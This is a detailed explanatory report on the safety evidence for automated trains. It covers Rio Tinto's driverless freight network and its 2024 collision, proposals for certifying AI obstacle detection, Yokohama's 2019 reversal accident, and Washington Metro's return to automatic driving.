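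People still do much of the driver's other work. Staff in Perth monitor the condition of each train, deal with its alarms and request repairs. Trackside detectors check for overheated bearings and dragging equipment, and their alarms stop the train automatically. Rio Tinto also kept enough drivers for shunting and for recovering trains that break down. Recovery puts people beside a disabled train on a line where driverless trains run.

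### The evidence before approval

Rio Tinto awarded the main contract in 2012 and began testing in earnest in 2014. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous trains get regulator's go-ahead in Australia* (2018) reports that software problems delayed the project in early 2016 and that the approved budget had reached $940 million by 2018. Supervised running began in the first quarter of 2017, with the system driving and a driver aboard to take over if needed.

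Rio Tinto (2018) announced that by the end of March 2018 about 65% of train-kilometres on the network were automatic, and that the automatic total had passed 3 million kilometres. Almost all the evidence from running the trains came from journeys with a driver. In October 2017 one train had travelled nearly 100 kilometres, from Wombat Junction to Paraburdoo, with nobody aboard. That is about one thirty-thousandth of the supervised distance. The journey showed that the train could complete the route without help, but one uneventful trip is almost no evidence of how often a train would have problems.

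The 3 million kilometres are much better evidence, though weaker than they may seem. Even if there was no serious accident in that distance and the driver never had to prevent one, the true rate could still have been as high as one per million kilometres. This follows from a standard statistical rule: if an event does not occur in n kilometres, its true rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. By August 2022 the driverless trains had covered more than 30 million kilometres, or roughly 7 million a year, so the supervised running alone could not rule out about seven serious accidents a year.

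A clean record may be partly due to drivers taking over and preventing accidents that would have counted against the system, so the number of interventions also matters. Neither Rio Tinto's announcement nor the regulator's statement included that number.

Like RATP, Rio Tinto therefore had to rely heavily on how the equipment was designed and who had checked it. The network had used the European signalling since 2015, three years before the drivers left. Independent experts in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off on the system's safety, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The page reports a talk by Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, who called convincing the regulator one of the project's biggest challenges. Rio Tinto took the regulator's staff on test runs during development, and the staff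 visited the Pilbara several times in the 18 months before approval.

Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) granted accreditation on 16 May 2018. It told the press that Rio Tinto had provided "evidence of its competency and capacity to manage the risks to rail safety" from the technology, which describes the company more than the trains. A French prefect authorises a particular system, whereas ONRSR accredits an operator, which then has a continuing duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONRSR promised close and regular monitoring. It did not say what accident rate Rio Tinto had to meet, or whether it had compared the automatic trains with driven ones.

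Rio Tinto introduced driverless trains in stages after approval. The first loaded driverless train travelled about 280 kilometres to the port of Cape Lambert on 10 July 2018, and the company completed deployment in December.

### Derailments and a broken coupling

In June 2023 about 30 wagons of an automatic train left the track some 20 kilometres from the port of Dampier, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*. An empty automatic train derailed about 120 kilometres south of Dampier on 11 February 2024. The automation may not have caused either derailment, since a cracked rail or a failed wheel would derail a driven train too. After the second derailment, a Rio Tinto executive said that the AutoHaul systems had "worked as required", according to QMEB's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*. If so, the likely cause lies in the track or the wagons.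 But this was the operator's own early judgement, and neither the company nor ONRSR appears to have published a cause for either derailment.

It can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the wagons or in the automatic driving. On 12 May 2024, a loaded train broke in two in the Chichester Ranges. ONRSR's early statement referred to a mechanical failure. The Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), based on workers' accounts, attributes the break to AutoHaul applying too much power as the train went over a summit. The train could have parted because a coupling was weak or because AutoHaul pulled too hard on a sound one. The union adds that trains often part at this spot and that poor handling can easily cause it, so a human driver could have made the same mistake.

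### The collision of 13 May 2024

The danger arose during the recovery of the broken train, which had done no great harm by itself. Most of what is publicly known about the danger comes from the union.

The train separated at 8:05 pm between its 18th and 19th wagons. Drivers took the front part away, leaving 222 loaded wagons standing on the line. Relief locomotives were to collect these wagons from the northern end, where a crew was waiting to help couple them. A second loaded train, with nobody aboard, was on the line to the south.

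Train protection normally keeps a train out of a section of track that another train occupies. A recovery locomotive has to enter such a section to reach the train it is collecting. According to the union, Rio Tinto had recently introduced an "On-Site" override for these movements, after an earlier collision at Marandoo. The procedure was for trains with drivers, who would speak to the lead shunter, the person in charge of coupling at the site, and stop short of the protected area.

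The union believes controllers sent this override to the second loaded train instead of the relief locomotives. A supervisor was supposed to check and approve the instruction first, so if the union is right, two people must have missed the error. A driver aboard would have been the next safeguard. The union says a driver who received the override had 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on automatically, and its account implies that this protection did not work on a train with nobody aboard.

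At about 12:10 am a mayday call warned the recovery crew of a possible collision. Two workers got off the disabled train, and four more were on the ground within metres of it. At about 12:23 am the second train hit the rear of the standing wagons. Its three locomotives derailed along with some wagons, but nobody was hurt.

If these times are right, somebody knew of the danger about 13 minutes before the impact. The union does not explain why nobody stopped the train. The controllers may have been unable to send it a stop command, or they may have misunderstood which train was moving. The reason matters because remote supervision is of little use if supervisors can see a collision coming but cannot prevent it.

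On the union's account, the controllers made the first error, but the system's design failed to stop it. Rio Tinto had kept a procedure that assumed a driver was on board, although most trains on the railway had none. The control system presumably recorded which trains were unattended, so it could have blocked the override from being sent to them. ORR asks for this kind of protection on train doors. Requiring a second person's approval is a weaker protection, since a supervisor who expects the instruction to be correct may approve it without noticing the train number.

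Rio Tinto initially said that no people had been in the vicinity. The union's first statement, *Workers lucky to be alive* (2024), disputed this and said there were five workers, though the union later said six. The disagreement is partly about distance. The crew was working on the train that was hit, but at the opposite end from the impact, and the 222 wagons would have stretched for about 2.2 kilometres. Had the coupling failed further back, the crew could have been much closer to the collision.

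The company also rejected the union's wider claims. After its own reviews, it said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures were safe. It nevertheless suspended the override during the investigation, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024), which cites the *Australian Financial Review*. The union takes the suspension as tacit confirmation that the procedure had failed. The suspension does suggest that the override was involved, but a careful operator would also suspend a procedure that was only under suspicion.

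ONRSR first described the accident differently. Its spokesperson said in *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (MacNamara, 2024) that the recovery train had reportedly hit the train it had come to collect. Rio Tinto's description of an automatic train hitting stationary wagons fits the union's version better. ONRSR said it was looking at how the signalling worked and whether people had followed it.

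An independent account of the causes would settle most of this, but none appears to be public. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported in July 2024 that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents to find their causes, had not taken up the case. ONRSR's formal investigations examine whether an operator broke the law. The investigations chapter of its *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) does not mention the collision. ONRSR had 33 investigations under way on 30 June 2025 and had laid charges in three others, which concerned other accidents.

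The case may still be open, as rail safety cases can take years. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes the investigation of a fatal derailment near Wallan, Victoria, in February 2020, for which two rail organisations were convicted and fined only in April 2024. For now, other railways that want to run trains without drivers have no confirmed account of what went wrong in the Pilbara, only a detailed explanation from a union with an interest in the matter and a general assurance from the operator.

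### Why passenger trains on open lines are still in trials

Rio Tinto largely avoided having to make its trains recognise what is ahead. This is harder to avoid for a passenger railway on an open main line. Its trains may be faster, more people live and work near the track, and hitting a fallen tree could injure hundreds of passengers. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats obstacle detection as mandatory for autonomous trains in an open environment, and states that these trains are expected to be at least as safe as today's.

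Learned perception, the obvious way to recognise obstacles, does not provide the kind of evidence that railway standards require. Engineers train a neural network on many examples of people, vehicles and other objects. Line 14's engineers could prove that a program obeyed a rule about position and speed because they could write the rule down, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for which arrangements of pixels show a person. Safety therefore depends on the training data as well as the code, and an error-free program may still miss a person in an unusual posture.

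Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022) worked out which parts of an unattended (GoA4) train the existing CENELEC standards could cover. They designed a controller for such a train on ordinary European lines and sorted its functions by whether they need AI.

| Function | Do existing railway standards suffice? |
|---|---|
| Supervising speed and movement authority, and braking | Yes |
| Measuring distance travelled and reading beacons on the track | Yes |
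| Radio communication with the signalling | Yes |
| Recording safety decisions | Yes |
| Automatic driving within the limits set by train protection | Yes, at a lower safety integrity level |
| Detecting obstacles | No |
| Reading signals and signs beside the track | No |
| Locating the train precisely from landmarks, for example to stop at a mark | No |
| Checking that passengers have boarded or left safely | No |
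| Noticing changes in the train's condition | No |

Modern trains with drivers already automate much the same functions as those in the upper half. Most of the functions in the lower half are things a driver does by looking and listening. Peleska and colleagues set aside the last function, judging the train's condition, because they could not say how well a replacement for an experienced driver's sense of it should perform. Rio Tinto gave that job to trackside detectors and staff in Perth.

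For the remaining four, they propose keeping AI out of the decisions. A neural network may report an obstacle and its distance, but a conventional program decides whether to use the service brakes or the emergency brakes. Two channels examine the scene by different methods, such as a camera and radar, and a voting program compares their results. If the distances differ, the program uses the shorter one. If the results continue to differ on whether there is an obstacle, it reports a failure and the train enters a degraded mode. Depending on the fault, the train may then slow down, hand over to a remote operator, or wait for a driver to board.

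The numerical benefit depends on the channels failing independently, as the lights and barriers do in CENELEC's level-crossing example. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels will miss one obstacle in a million. But if one miss in ten happens because the object resembles nothing in either channel's training data, both will miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The voting program would not detect these misses, because the two channels would agree. Peleska and colleagues say they have devised a way to check independence, but they leave it out of the paper.

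Testing the channels is also difficult because possible obstacles vary without limit. Testers have to divide obstacles into classes and assume that a few examples represent each class. A person might put all fallen trees in one class, but a neural network might detect a bare trunk and miss a leafy one.

To judge this part of the design, the three authors used ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly for road vehicles. It requires a safety case covering every environment the product will operate in. They concluded that freight trains and metros using their design could be certified on this basis. They ruled out high-speed passenger trains because they found experimental evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. At a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 556 metres to stop from 120 km/h and about 1,540 metres from 200 km/h.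 The sensors would therefore have to recognise a person from almost three times as far away at the higher speed.

This was a thought experiment about a controller that nobody had built, and later papers made more cautious claims. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023), a follow-up to the same work, notes that approved standards for certifying autonomous trains were not yet available and that real certification would also need a numerical risk analysis. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) offers methods for checking a train's perception under ANSI/UL 4600 but calls full certification "currently out of reach".

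Rio Tinto has also been cautious about adopting AI cameras and sensors. By May 2023 its locomotives had carried equipment from two suppliers over about 10,000 kilometres of the network, according to Hitachi Rail's *Australia* (2023). This was still a study, although the railway's trains had already covered more than 30 million kilometres without drivers.

Europe has had a common specification for GoA2 on main lines since 2023, but the higher grades are still at the demonstration stage. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues describe one demonstrator in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*. It runs on a lightly used line of about 20 kilometres between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov in Czechia, with several unprotected level crossings where a train must cope with road vehicles and animals. The test vehicle is a converted railcar with cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and a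 remote-control link. The project scheduled its trials there for early 2026.

The trials cover more than 20 uses, including stopping at platforms, braking for obstacles and handing control to a remote driver. They also test whether equipment from different suppliers works together, which a mining company that owns its whole railway can settle by contract. The specification was unfinished when the engineers planned the trials, so they had to devise interim solutions for perception and positioning. They intend to use the results to refine the specification.

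Even complete success would leave a large gap in the evidence. The railcar would have to travel the line 150,000 times to match the 3 million kilometres that AutoHaul covered with a driver aboard before ONRSR approved it, and even that distance was too short to establish a low accident rate on its own.

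## The Yokohama accident of 2019 and the record of unattended lines

An accident on an unattended passenger line in Yokohama, Japan, is much better documented than the Pilbara collision. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at the end of the track. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021).

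The line's small rubber-tyred trains run for 10.8 kilometres between Shin-Sugita and Kanazawa-Hakkei. They carried an average of 52,790 passengers a day in the year before the accident, according to the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について* (2019), a report to a council committee. The operator opened the line with drivers in 1989, introduced automatic driving with crew aboard in 1992 and removed the crew in 1994. By 2019 it had run trains unattended for 25 years.

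### Eight seconds at Shin-Sugita

At 20:14:40 the equipment at Shin-Sugita station commanded the train to set itself for the outbound direction. A second later the train sent back a signal that it had done so. At 20:14:57 it started moving towards the buffer, which it hit eight seconds later at about 25 km/h. The buffer's designers had allowed for 10 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the train hit the buffer with about six times the energy they had planned for.

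Two controllers were watching the line's trains and stations on monitors and saw no alarm before the train departed. The first sign of trouble they reported was an indication that the train's emergency brake had come on, which the collision had caused, probably by jolting a door open. Then a passenger called from the train to say that it had run backwards. Two people supervising a whole line could hardly have noticed one train moving the wrong way and stopped it within eight seconds.

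A driver would have had a much better chance of stopping the train before it hit the buffer, 24.5 metres away. A railway journalist argued in an article on grape Japan that a driver would have noticed the reversal at once. The recorded speeds show that the train accelerated at about 0.87 metres per second squared. If a driver had started braking at 1 metre per second squared five seconds after the train began to move, it would have stopped about 20 metres from its starting point.

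### How a broken wire reversed the train

Two wires running the length of the train carried the direction signal to the motor controllers. One was live when the train was to run outbound, and the other when it was to run inbound. The controllers also stored their last direction, which determined what they did if neither wire was live.

| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Response of the motor controllers |
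|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Do not drive |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the previous direction |

The outbound wire broke during a trip that had left Shin-Sugita at 19:15. Both wires were then without voltage, but the motors kept their previous direction, which was correct, and the train reached Kanazawa-Hakkei normally. It ran back to Shin-Sugita on the inbound wire, which still worked. When the station then commanded the outbound direction, both wires were again without voltage. The motors kept the inbound direction, and the next command to accelerate drove the train into the buffer. The train had carried passengers for most of an hour with the broken wire. Its recorder had logged the loss of voltage, but nothing had raised an alarm.

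Three protections might have prevented the collision. In one, the station compared the direction it had commanded with the direction the train reported, and would have held the train if they differed. But the train's report came from a different pair of wires, which selected the leading cab and were working, so the two directions matched.

The designers originally planned to take the report from the wires that controlled the motors. They changed this because a train that stopped slightly too far along a platform could creep backwards to correct its position. The motor wires would then be set to reverse while the train's official direction stayed the same, so the station would have registered a mismatch. To avoid these false errors, the designers gave up the comparison that would have caught the broken wire.

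The second protection was a device on the train to detect backward movement. It compared the direction the wheels were turning with the direction indicated by the live direction wire. Because both wires were dead, it had no direction to compare with the wheels' and did not act. Its manufacturer was mainly thinking of a train rolling back slowly as it started uphill.

The third was an automatic emergency brake for trains that ran past the stopping point at the terminus. An antenna in the leading car triggered the brake on entering the last section of track. Because the train was officially outbound, the active antenna was in the car furthest from the buffer. The other end of the train hit the buffer 86 millimetres before that antenna reached the last section.

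The wire had probably been resting on the sharp edge of a steel plate since the train was built in 2013, and vibration gradually wore through its 0.4-millimetre insulation until it broke. The fitters could not see the edge behind the bundle of cables, and nobody inspected the wiring there afterwards. The factory's final test showed only that the wires conducted electricity. The operator's monthly inspection, eleven days before the accident, recorded the wiring as good. Examining each wire would have meant taking much of the bundle apart, so inspectors mainly checked that the equipment worked, and it kept working while the insulation wore away.

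### What the designers had assumed

The operator and the train's manufacturer held 32 design review meetings between December 2008 and June 2010, and another 31 meetings included the makers of the devices. The companies considered what would happen if command wires broke in some control circuits, but not in the circuit that set the train's direction. All of them told investigators that they had never imagined a train reversing like this.

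The Japan Transport Safety Board traces the hazard to the new trains' combination of two designs that had each worked well. On ordinary Japanese trains, the motor controller stores its last direction, which does no harm because the command to accelerate generally reaches the motors only if a direction has been set. The line's older trains sent the two commands separately, but their controllers did not store the direction, so a train with a broken direction wire would not have moved. The new trains sent the commands separately and also had controllers that stored the last direction.

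Each company had relied on another to prevent the problem:

- The operator thought the train's manufacturer was responsible for the whole design. It was replacing its trains for the first time and had few engineers.
- The manufacturer, which had never designed a train for this kind of line, thought the makers of the devices were responsible for the safety of each one.
- The maker of the motor controllers assumed that another circuit would check the direction before any command to accelerate arrived.
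- The manufacturer regarded the detector of backward movement as an important safeguard, while its maker considered it a secondary function.

The detailed specifications for both devices arrived near the end of the design work and did not explain the devices' unusual features. The device makers also withheld some information as trade secrets. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (2022), by Ishida of the safety board and Yamamoto, formerly of the board, identifies the fundamental cause as a motor control system that followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. That design relied partly on the driver for safety, and nobody had worked out which of its assumptions would fail without one.

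The authorities' review can hardly have included a detailed check of how the finished devices would work together. The governor of Kanagawa Prefecture approved the new design in December 2009, two months after the operator applied and about half a year before the design meetings ended.

The safety board recommends two methods of systematic analysis that were still uncommon for trains built for Japanese railways. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts consider each component in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident, such as a train running backwards, and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. Either method could have found the problem, provided the analysts considered a train that had just changed direction, because a broken wire would have had no effect on a train between stations.

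### Why years of service had not exposed the fault

Most of the line's 25 years without crew were irrelevant to this fault, because the new trains had only entered service in February 2011. Even so, the train in the accident had covered about 522,000 kilometres. If the 16 trains built by 2014 averaged about the same, the fleet had run some 8 million kilometres, more than twice the distance Rio Tinto's trains ran under supervision before approval.

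Those kilometres provided no evidence about what a train would do with a broken direction wire, because the wires had apparently been intact until that evening. A long record is good evidence about how a system handles common conditions, but it is nearly worthless for detecting a dangerous response to a rare failure, which can stay hidden until the failure happens.

A deliberate test would have exposed the fault quickly. After the accident, investigators took another train of the same type to a test track in the depot, set it to run inbound, disconnected the outbound wire and commanded it to leave outbound, but it set off inbound. The test needed only one train and a short track, and the manufacturer could have done it before the trains carried passengers.

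Japan's other unattended lines gave no warning either, because their trains worked differently. After the accident, six other operators checked their designs and found that none of their trains would move with both direction wires dead. Their systems also compared several sources of information about the direction before departure and held the train if these disagreed. No one had noticed before the accident that the Yokohama line lacked a protection all the others had.

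### From drivers back to unattended trains

The operator stopped all its trains after the collision. Three days later it resumed about 60% of the usual service with drivers, according to Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers*. The line could do this because its trains still had manual controls, whereas a railway without cabs or drivers would have had to stay closed.

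Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, then set up a panel of academics, research institutes and the seven operators of such lines. The panel's conclusions are in MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), an interim report on preventing accidents on driverless railways. The later dates come from the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドライン自動運転再開後の状況について* (2019), which covers the return to automatic running.

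| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The accident; the operator stops all trains |
| 3 June | The ministry tells the six other operators to take particular care where trains reverse |
| 4 June | Yokohama trains run again, with drivers |
| 14 June | The panel confirms that the other operators' trains would not move with this wire broken |
| 27 June | Engineers report to the panel that a faulty relay could also reverse a train |
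| 19 July | The panel accepts the operator's proposed changes |
| 31 August | Automatic running resumes with staff aboard, at 65% of the earlier number of trains |
| 6 September | Unattended running resumes, with staff watching from the platforms at the termini |
| 5 October | The platform watch ends |
| 2 December | The full timetable returns |

The operator made four changes to the trains:

- A train could no longer leave unless one of the direction wires was live, and its report to the station now came from those wires.
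- The motor controllers would drive only when exactly one direction wire was live.
- The emergency brake would come on if a train moved while both wires were dead.
- The operator removed the relay that let trains creep backwards automatically, because a fault in it could swap the two directions.

Any one of the first three would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe, so the design no longer depends on a single check. The fourth removed a dangerous piece of automation, so somebody now has to correct a train's position manually if it overshoots its stopping point. The operator accepted this small amount of extra human work.

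The panel accepted the changes because Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute had assessed them as effective and other operators already used similar protections. Ministry staff attended overnight tests on the line before automatic running resumed. The six days of supervised running could show whether the modified trains worked properly in ordinary service, but the argument that they would not reverse again rested on the design and the tests.

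### An investigator that does not prosecute

The safety board is a government body that investigates accidents to find their causes and prevent others, and its reports do not assign blame or liability. People may be more willing to explain a mistake to its investigators than to a regulator like Australia's, which may be preparing a case against them. The Yokohama report includes frank and contradictory statements from the companies about who they thought was responsible for what. Without these statements, the board could have explained the broken wire but not why the people at 63 meetings failed to consider it.

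Takeshima (2025) explains in *Initiatives Enhancing Safe Operation of Japanese Railways* that the board investigates all train collisions, derailments and fires, but investigates other accidents mainly when somebody has died. Nobody died at Yokohama, and the official classification did not count hitting a buffer as a train collision, so the board took the case under a rule for "particularly rare and exceptional" accidents. Without such discretion, an investigator can miss a new type of failure because the first example was mild.

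It also gave the ministry its initial findings before it had finished investigating, on 14 June 2019, thirteen days after the accident and in time for the panel's first meeting. An interim report followed in February 2020. The final report came in February 2021, when unattended trains had been running again for 17 months. The early findings were enough to correct the fault, but the conclusions about how the companies had designed the trains came too late to influence the decision to restart.

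The board can recommend measures to the transport minister but does not impose them. It recommended that the ministry make operators and manufacturers agree on who is responsible for the whole system, identify hazards before design begins, and verify the result afterwards. The panel met again in March 2021 to discuss the ministry's response, according to MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021).

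### Osaka, Kuala Lumpur and degraded mode

Japan had already had a worse accident at a terminus. On 5 October 1993 an unattended train in Osaka failed to stop at Suminoekoen and ran into the structure at the end of the line, injuring 215 people. According to Japan Trains Live, an unofficial railway site, the line reopened on 19 November with crew aboard. By 2019 it was running unattended again. Japan had no permanent body for investigating railway accidents until 2001.

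The Osaka train was going the right way but did not stop, so the changes made at Yokohama would probably not have helped. In July 2019 the ministry's panel chose brake failure as the next hazard to analyse, even though it had just satisfied itself about the measures against reversing. This was sensible, because correcting the cause of the latest accident does little to prevent accidents with other causes.

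On 24 May 2021, a member of staff was manually driving an empty train on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line, which normally runs unattended, when it collided head-on with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers. More than 200 people were hurt. Malaysia's transport ministry attributed the collision to the driver, who had set off in the wrong direction. Since the trains collided, the automatic protection that normally keeps them apart cannot have been fully effective for the manually driven one.

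Degraded mode is a recurring source of danger on lines without drivers. Rio Tinto's override collision also happened during the recovery of a failed train. On another Japanese line, an earthquake derailed a driverless train. About ten minutes later, a controller turned the power back on, hoping to move the train to a station by remote control, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor. In each case, people were doing something unusual without some of the normal protection and with incomplete information about the train.

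These cases are too few to show how much riskier degraded mode is, but the difference could be very large. Suppose a line spends one hour in every thousand in degraded mode, and half of its serious accidents happen then. Its accident rate per hour would be about a thousand times as high in degraded mode as in normal running. An average over all hours would not show this difference. Staff on an unattended line may also get little practice at driving, because they are needed to drive only when something has failed.

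Yokohama does not fit this pattern, because everything appeared normal until the impact. The same was true of the 2009 collision in Washington, where the signalling had failed to detect a stationary train. Preventing either accident required equipment that could detect its own failure, or a person close enough to see what was happening and stop the train. Better recovery procedures would not have prevented them.

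### Comparing unattended lines with driven ones

There is no fair worldwide comparison of accident rates on unattended and driven metros. Unattended lines are mostly newer, and many have platform doors and no level crossings, so a lower accident rate on them would not show that removing the driver had made them safer.

In the year to March 2024, Japan's railways had 680 operating accidents, in which 293 people died. Level-crossing accidents and personal injury accidents, such as trains hitting people on the track or at the platform edge, made up 94% of the accidents and 290 of the deaths. Takeshima breaks the figures down by type of accident, not by grade of automation. But Japan built its unattended lines without level crossings and with full-height platform doors, according to MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ（概要）* (2022), the summary of a study of driverless operation. These lines would avoid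 most such accidents even with drivers.

Leaving out those categories would not make the comparison fair either. Only nine of the accidents were collisions, derailments or fires, and they caused one death. Nine events are too few to estimate well the risk of rare disasters like the one at Amagasaki, near Osaka, in 2005, when a driver took a curve too fast and 107 people died. The official classification also puts the Yokohama accident among the personal injuries, so a count of train accidents alone would omit it.

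At 52,790 passengers a day, the Yokohama line would have carried about 480 million in its 25 years without crew. If the 2019 accident was its only one of the kind, the observed rate is roughly one per 480 million journeys. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 19 billion to one in 86 million, a range of more than two hundredfold. The estimate probably also overstates the risk on unattended lines in general, because this line was chosen for having had an accident.

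A better comparison would change only the staffing on a given line. MLIT takes roughly this approach for future projects. A driverless train on an existing line should be at least as safe as that line was before, while a new line should be as safe as others that are equally well separated from their surroundings. Line 1 in Paris comes close, but it had both doors on every platform and a driver on every passenger train for only about seven months in 2011. Serious accidents are so rare that seven months is far too short a baseline.

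## Washington: automatic driving withdrawn in 2009 and restored

Washington's Metrorail has run the same lines with both computers and people driving, so it allows a more direct comparison than most railways. An operator stayed in the cab throughout, whether trains were driven manually or semi-automatically (GoA2). The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the system, switched automatic driving off after a fatal collision in 2009 and restored it line by line between December 2024 and June 2025. A regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), had to approve each step. It approved one line, refused to extend automatic driving to the next, and then approved all the others within about ten weeks.

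### The collision of June 2009

WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024) explains that Metrorail keeps train protection separate from automatic driving. Rio Tinto's railway does the same. Metrorail's protection system works the same way whether a person or a computer is driving. The automatic driving system uses markers on the track to stop trains at platforms.

The protection system uses track circuits to detect trains. Equipment sends an electrical signal along a section of rail, and a train's wheels and axles short-circuit it. If the signal doesn't arrive, the system treats the section as occupied. A faulty circuit may register a signal even when a train is there, and the system then lets the next train approach as if the line were clear.

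In June 2009 a track circuit near Fort Totten station on the Red Line failed to detect a stopped train. Another train ran into it, and nine people died. The operator in the moving train's cab could not prevent the collision. The federal National Transportation Safety Board identified the faulty circuit in 2010, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025).

In an interview for ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the fault had nothing to do with automatic driving. Manual driving relied on the same track circuits, so switching to it did not remove the fault. It probably still gave some protection, because an operator who is driving has to look ahead constantly and may brake sooner for a train the signalling has missed. Switching to manual driving was a sensible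 precaution while nobody knew how many other circuits might fail in the same way.

It is harder to explain why the precaution lasted fifteen years. Clarke says the crash "paralyzed" the agency's plans for automation. WMATA also had to replace a generation of track circuits with a more reliable model, bring its maintenance procedures into line with the manufacturer's, and adjust the markers that trains use to stop. Oversight of the railway changed hands twice in the meantime, and in 2021 the new commission ordered the entire 7000-series fleet out of service after a derailment. Automatic driving also stayed off by default until somebody argued that it was safe.

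### The evidence for restoring it

By September 2024 WMATA had tested automatic driving over more than 3,500 station stops, using more than a quarter of its fleet. No train passed a red signal, and the agency observed no safety problems. The trains' stopping performance exceeded the agency's 98% threshold.

That threshold was very loose. Metrorail's trains make about 1.15 million station stops a month, according to WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), so a 2% failure rate would mean 23,000 bad stops a month. The tests showed that automatic driving basically worked, but the sample was too small to measure rare errors. In service, automatic trains on the Red Line initially ran past the stopping point about once in 3,200 stops. At that rate, 3,500 test stops would produce about one overrun on average, with a one in three chance of none.

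WMATA also changed its operating rules. Operators would still drive manually in severe weather, on slippery rails, past track workers, and when trains in both directions shared one track. Before reaching a work zone, an operator would contact a controller and switch to manual driving, then ask permission to resume automatic driving at the next station after the work zone. Operators spent a day in the classroom and four hours in a simulator, and had to score 100% on an assessment of eight skills.

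The commission concurred on 9 December 2024, for the Red Line only. Concurrence means the agency has properly carried out its own process for finding and reducing hazards, according to the commission's annual report, WMSC (2026). It does not certify an accident rate. The commission can still suspend service, remove equipment and issue fines after it concurs.

The same letter allowed Red Line trains to return to their original design speeds. Because train speeds and automatic driving changed at the same time, it is harder to attribute later problems to automatic driving alone.

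### Station overruns and the refusal

Automatic trains began carrying Red Line passengers on 15 December 2024, and many of them stopped in the wrong place. In a station overrun, a train goes past the marker at the end of the platform and cannot let passengers off there. Most of WMATA's trains have eight cars and fill the platform, so they have little room for error.

By late January the commission had counted 133 overruns on the Red Line, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). WMATA found that operators had contributed by misusing two buttons, one that cancelled a station stop and one that stopped automatic operation. It told them never to use the first, and to use the second only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was approaching too fast. Overruns that operators had helped to cause in this way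 were still counted as automatic.

Other overruns had technical causes. Judiciary Square station had 46, which WMATA attributed to 7000-series cars falsely detecting a marker on the track.

By 8 April 2025 the commission had counted 217 overruns in automatic mode and 21 in manual mode. It had refused to let WMATA extend automatic driving to the Green Line because it found that the agency had not adequately identified and reduced the hazard of overruns. A train that overruns might hit track workers or equipment beyond the platform, and passengers may be unable to get off in an emergency (WMSC, 2025). An overrun had already killed an operator in 1996, when a train ran past the platform at Shady Grove and hit a parked train.

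WMATA interpreted the record very differently, calculating that 99.97% of automatic stops had been correct. It pointed out that the federal regulator does not require agencies to report overruns, and that the two similar agencies it had consulted do not record them as safety events. But those agencies' platforms are two cars longer than their usual trains, so a train there can overrun somewhat and still have all its doors at the platform. WMATA also argued that its rules for protecting track workers work the same way in automatic and manual driving.

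The counts of 217 and 21 need to be compared with the total number of stops in each mode. The commission did not give those totals, but WMATA's figures allow an estimate.

| Period | Overruns in manual mode, all lines | Overruns in automatic mode, Red Line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 24 | 84 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 24 | 69 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 25 | 46 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 17 | 13 |

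Automatic trains overran 212 times in 674,249 stops, or about once in 3,200. Manually driven trains overran 90 times in about 3.6 million stops, or about once in 40,000, assuming that trains across the system made 1.15 million stops a month. An automatic train was therefore about twelve times as likely to overrun at each stop. The commission's raw counts differ by a factor of ten, which is close to this ratio.

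However, if the number of automatic stops per day stayed constant, the ratio fell from about 18 in the first month to about 4 in the last three weeks. WMATA could reasonably claim that its corrections were working, but three weeks was too short to show that the improvement would last.

### From refusal to the whole system

Before it would concur for the Green and Yellow lines, the commission required WMATA to meet several conditions, listed in WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2025):

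- establish a formal process for reviewing overruns
- give a schedule for correcting the antennas and software of the 7000-series cars
- add protection for people working within 800 feet of the stopping point
- report monthly on whether operators, controllers and track workers were following the rules
- explain how and when it would disable the button that cancelled station stops
- restore a rule that operators must contact controllers, or find another way to protect track workers from automatic trains

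None of these conditions set a maximum rate of overruns. The commission told WMATA that its goal of stopping correctly 99% of the time was not a safety threshold (WMSC, 2025), but it does not appear to have proposed one. WMATA could therefore meet the conditions while the overruns continued.

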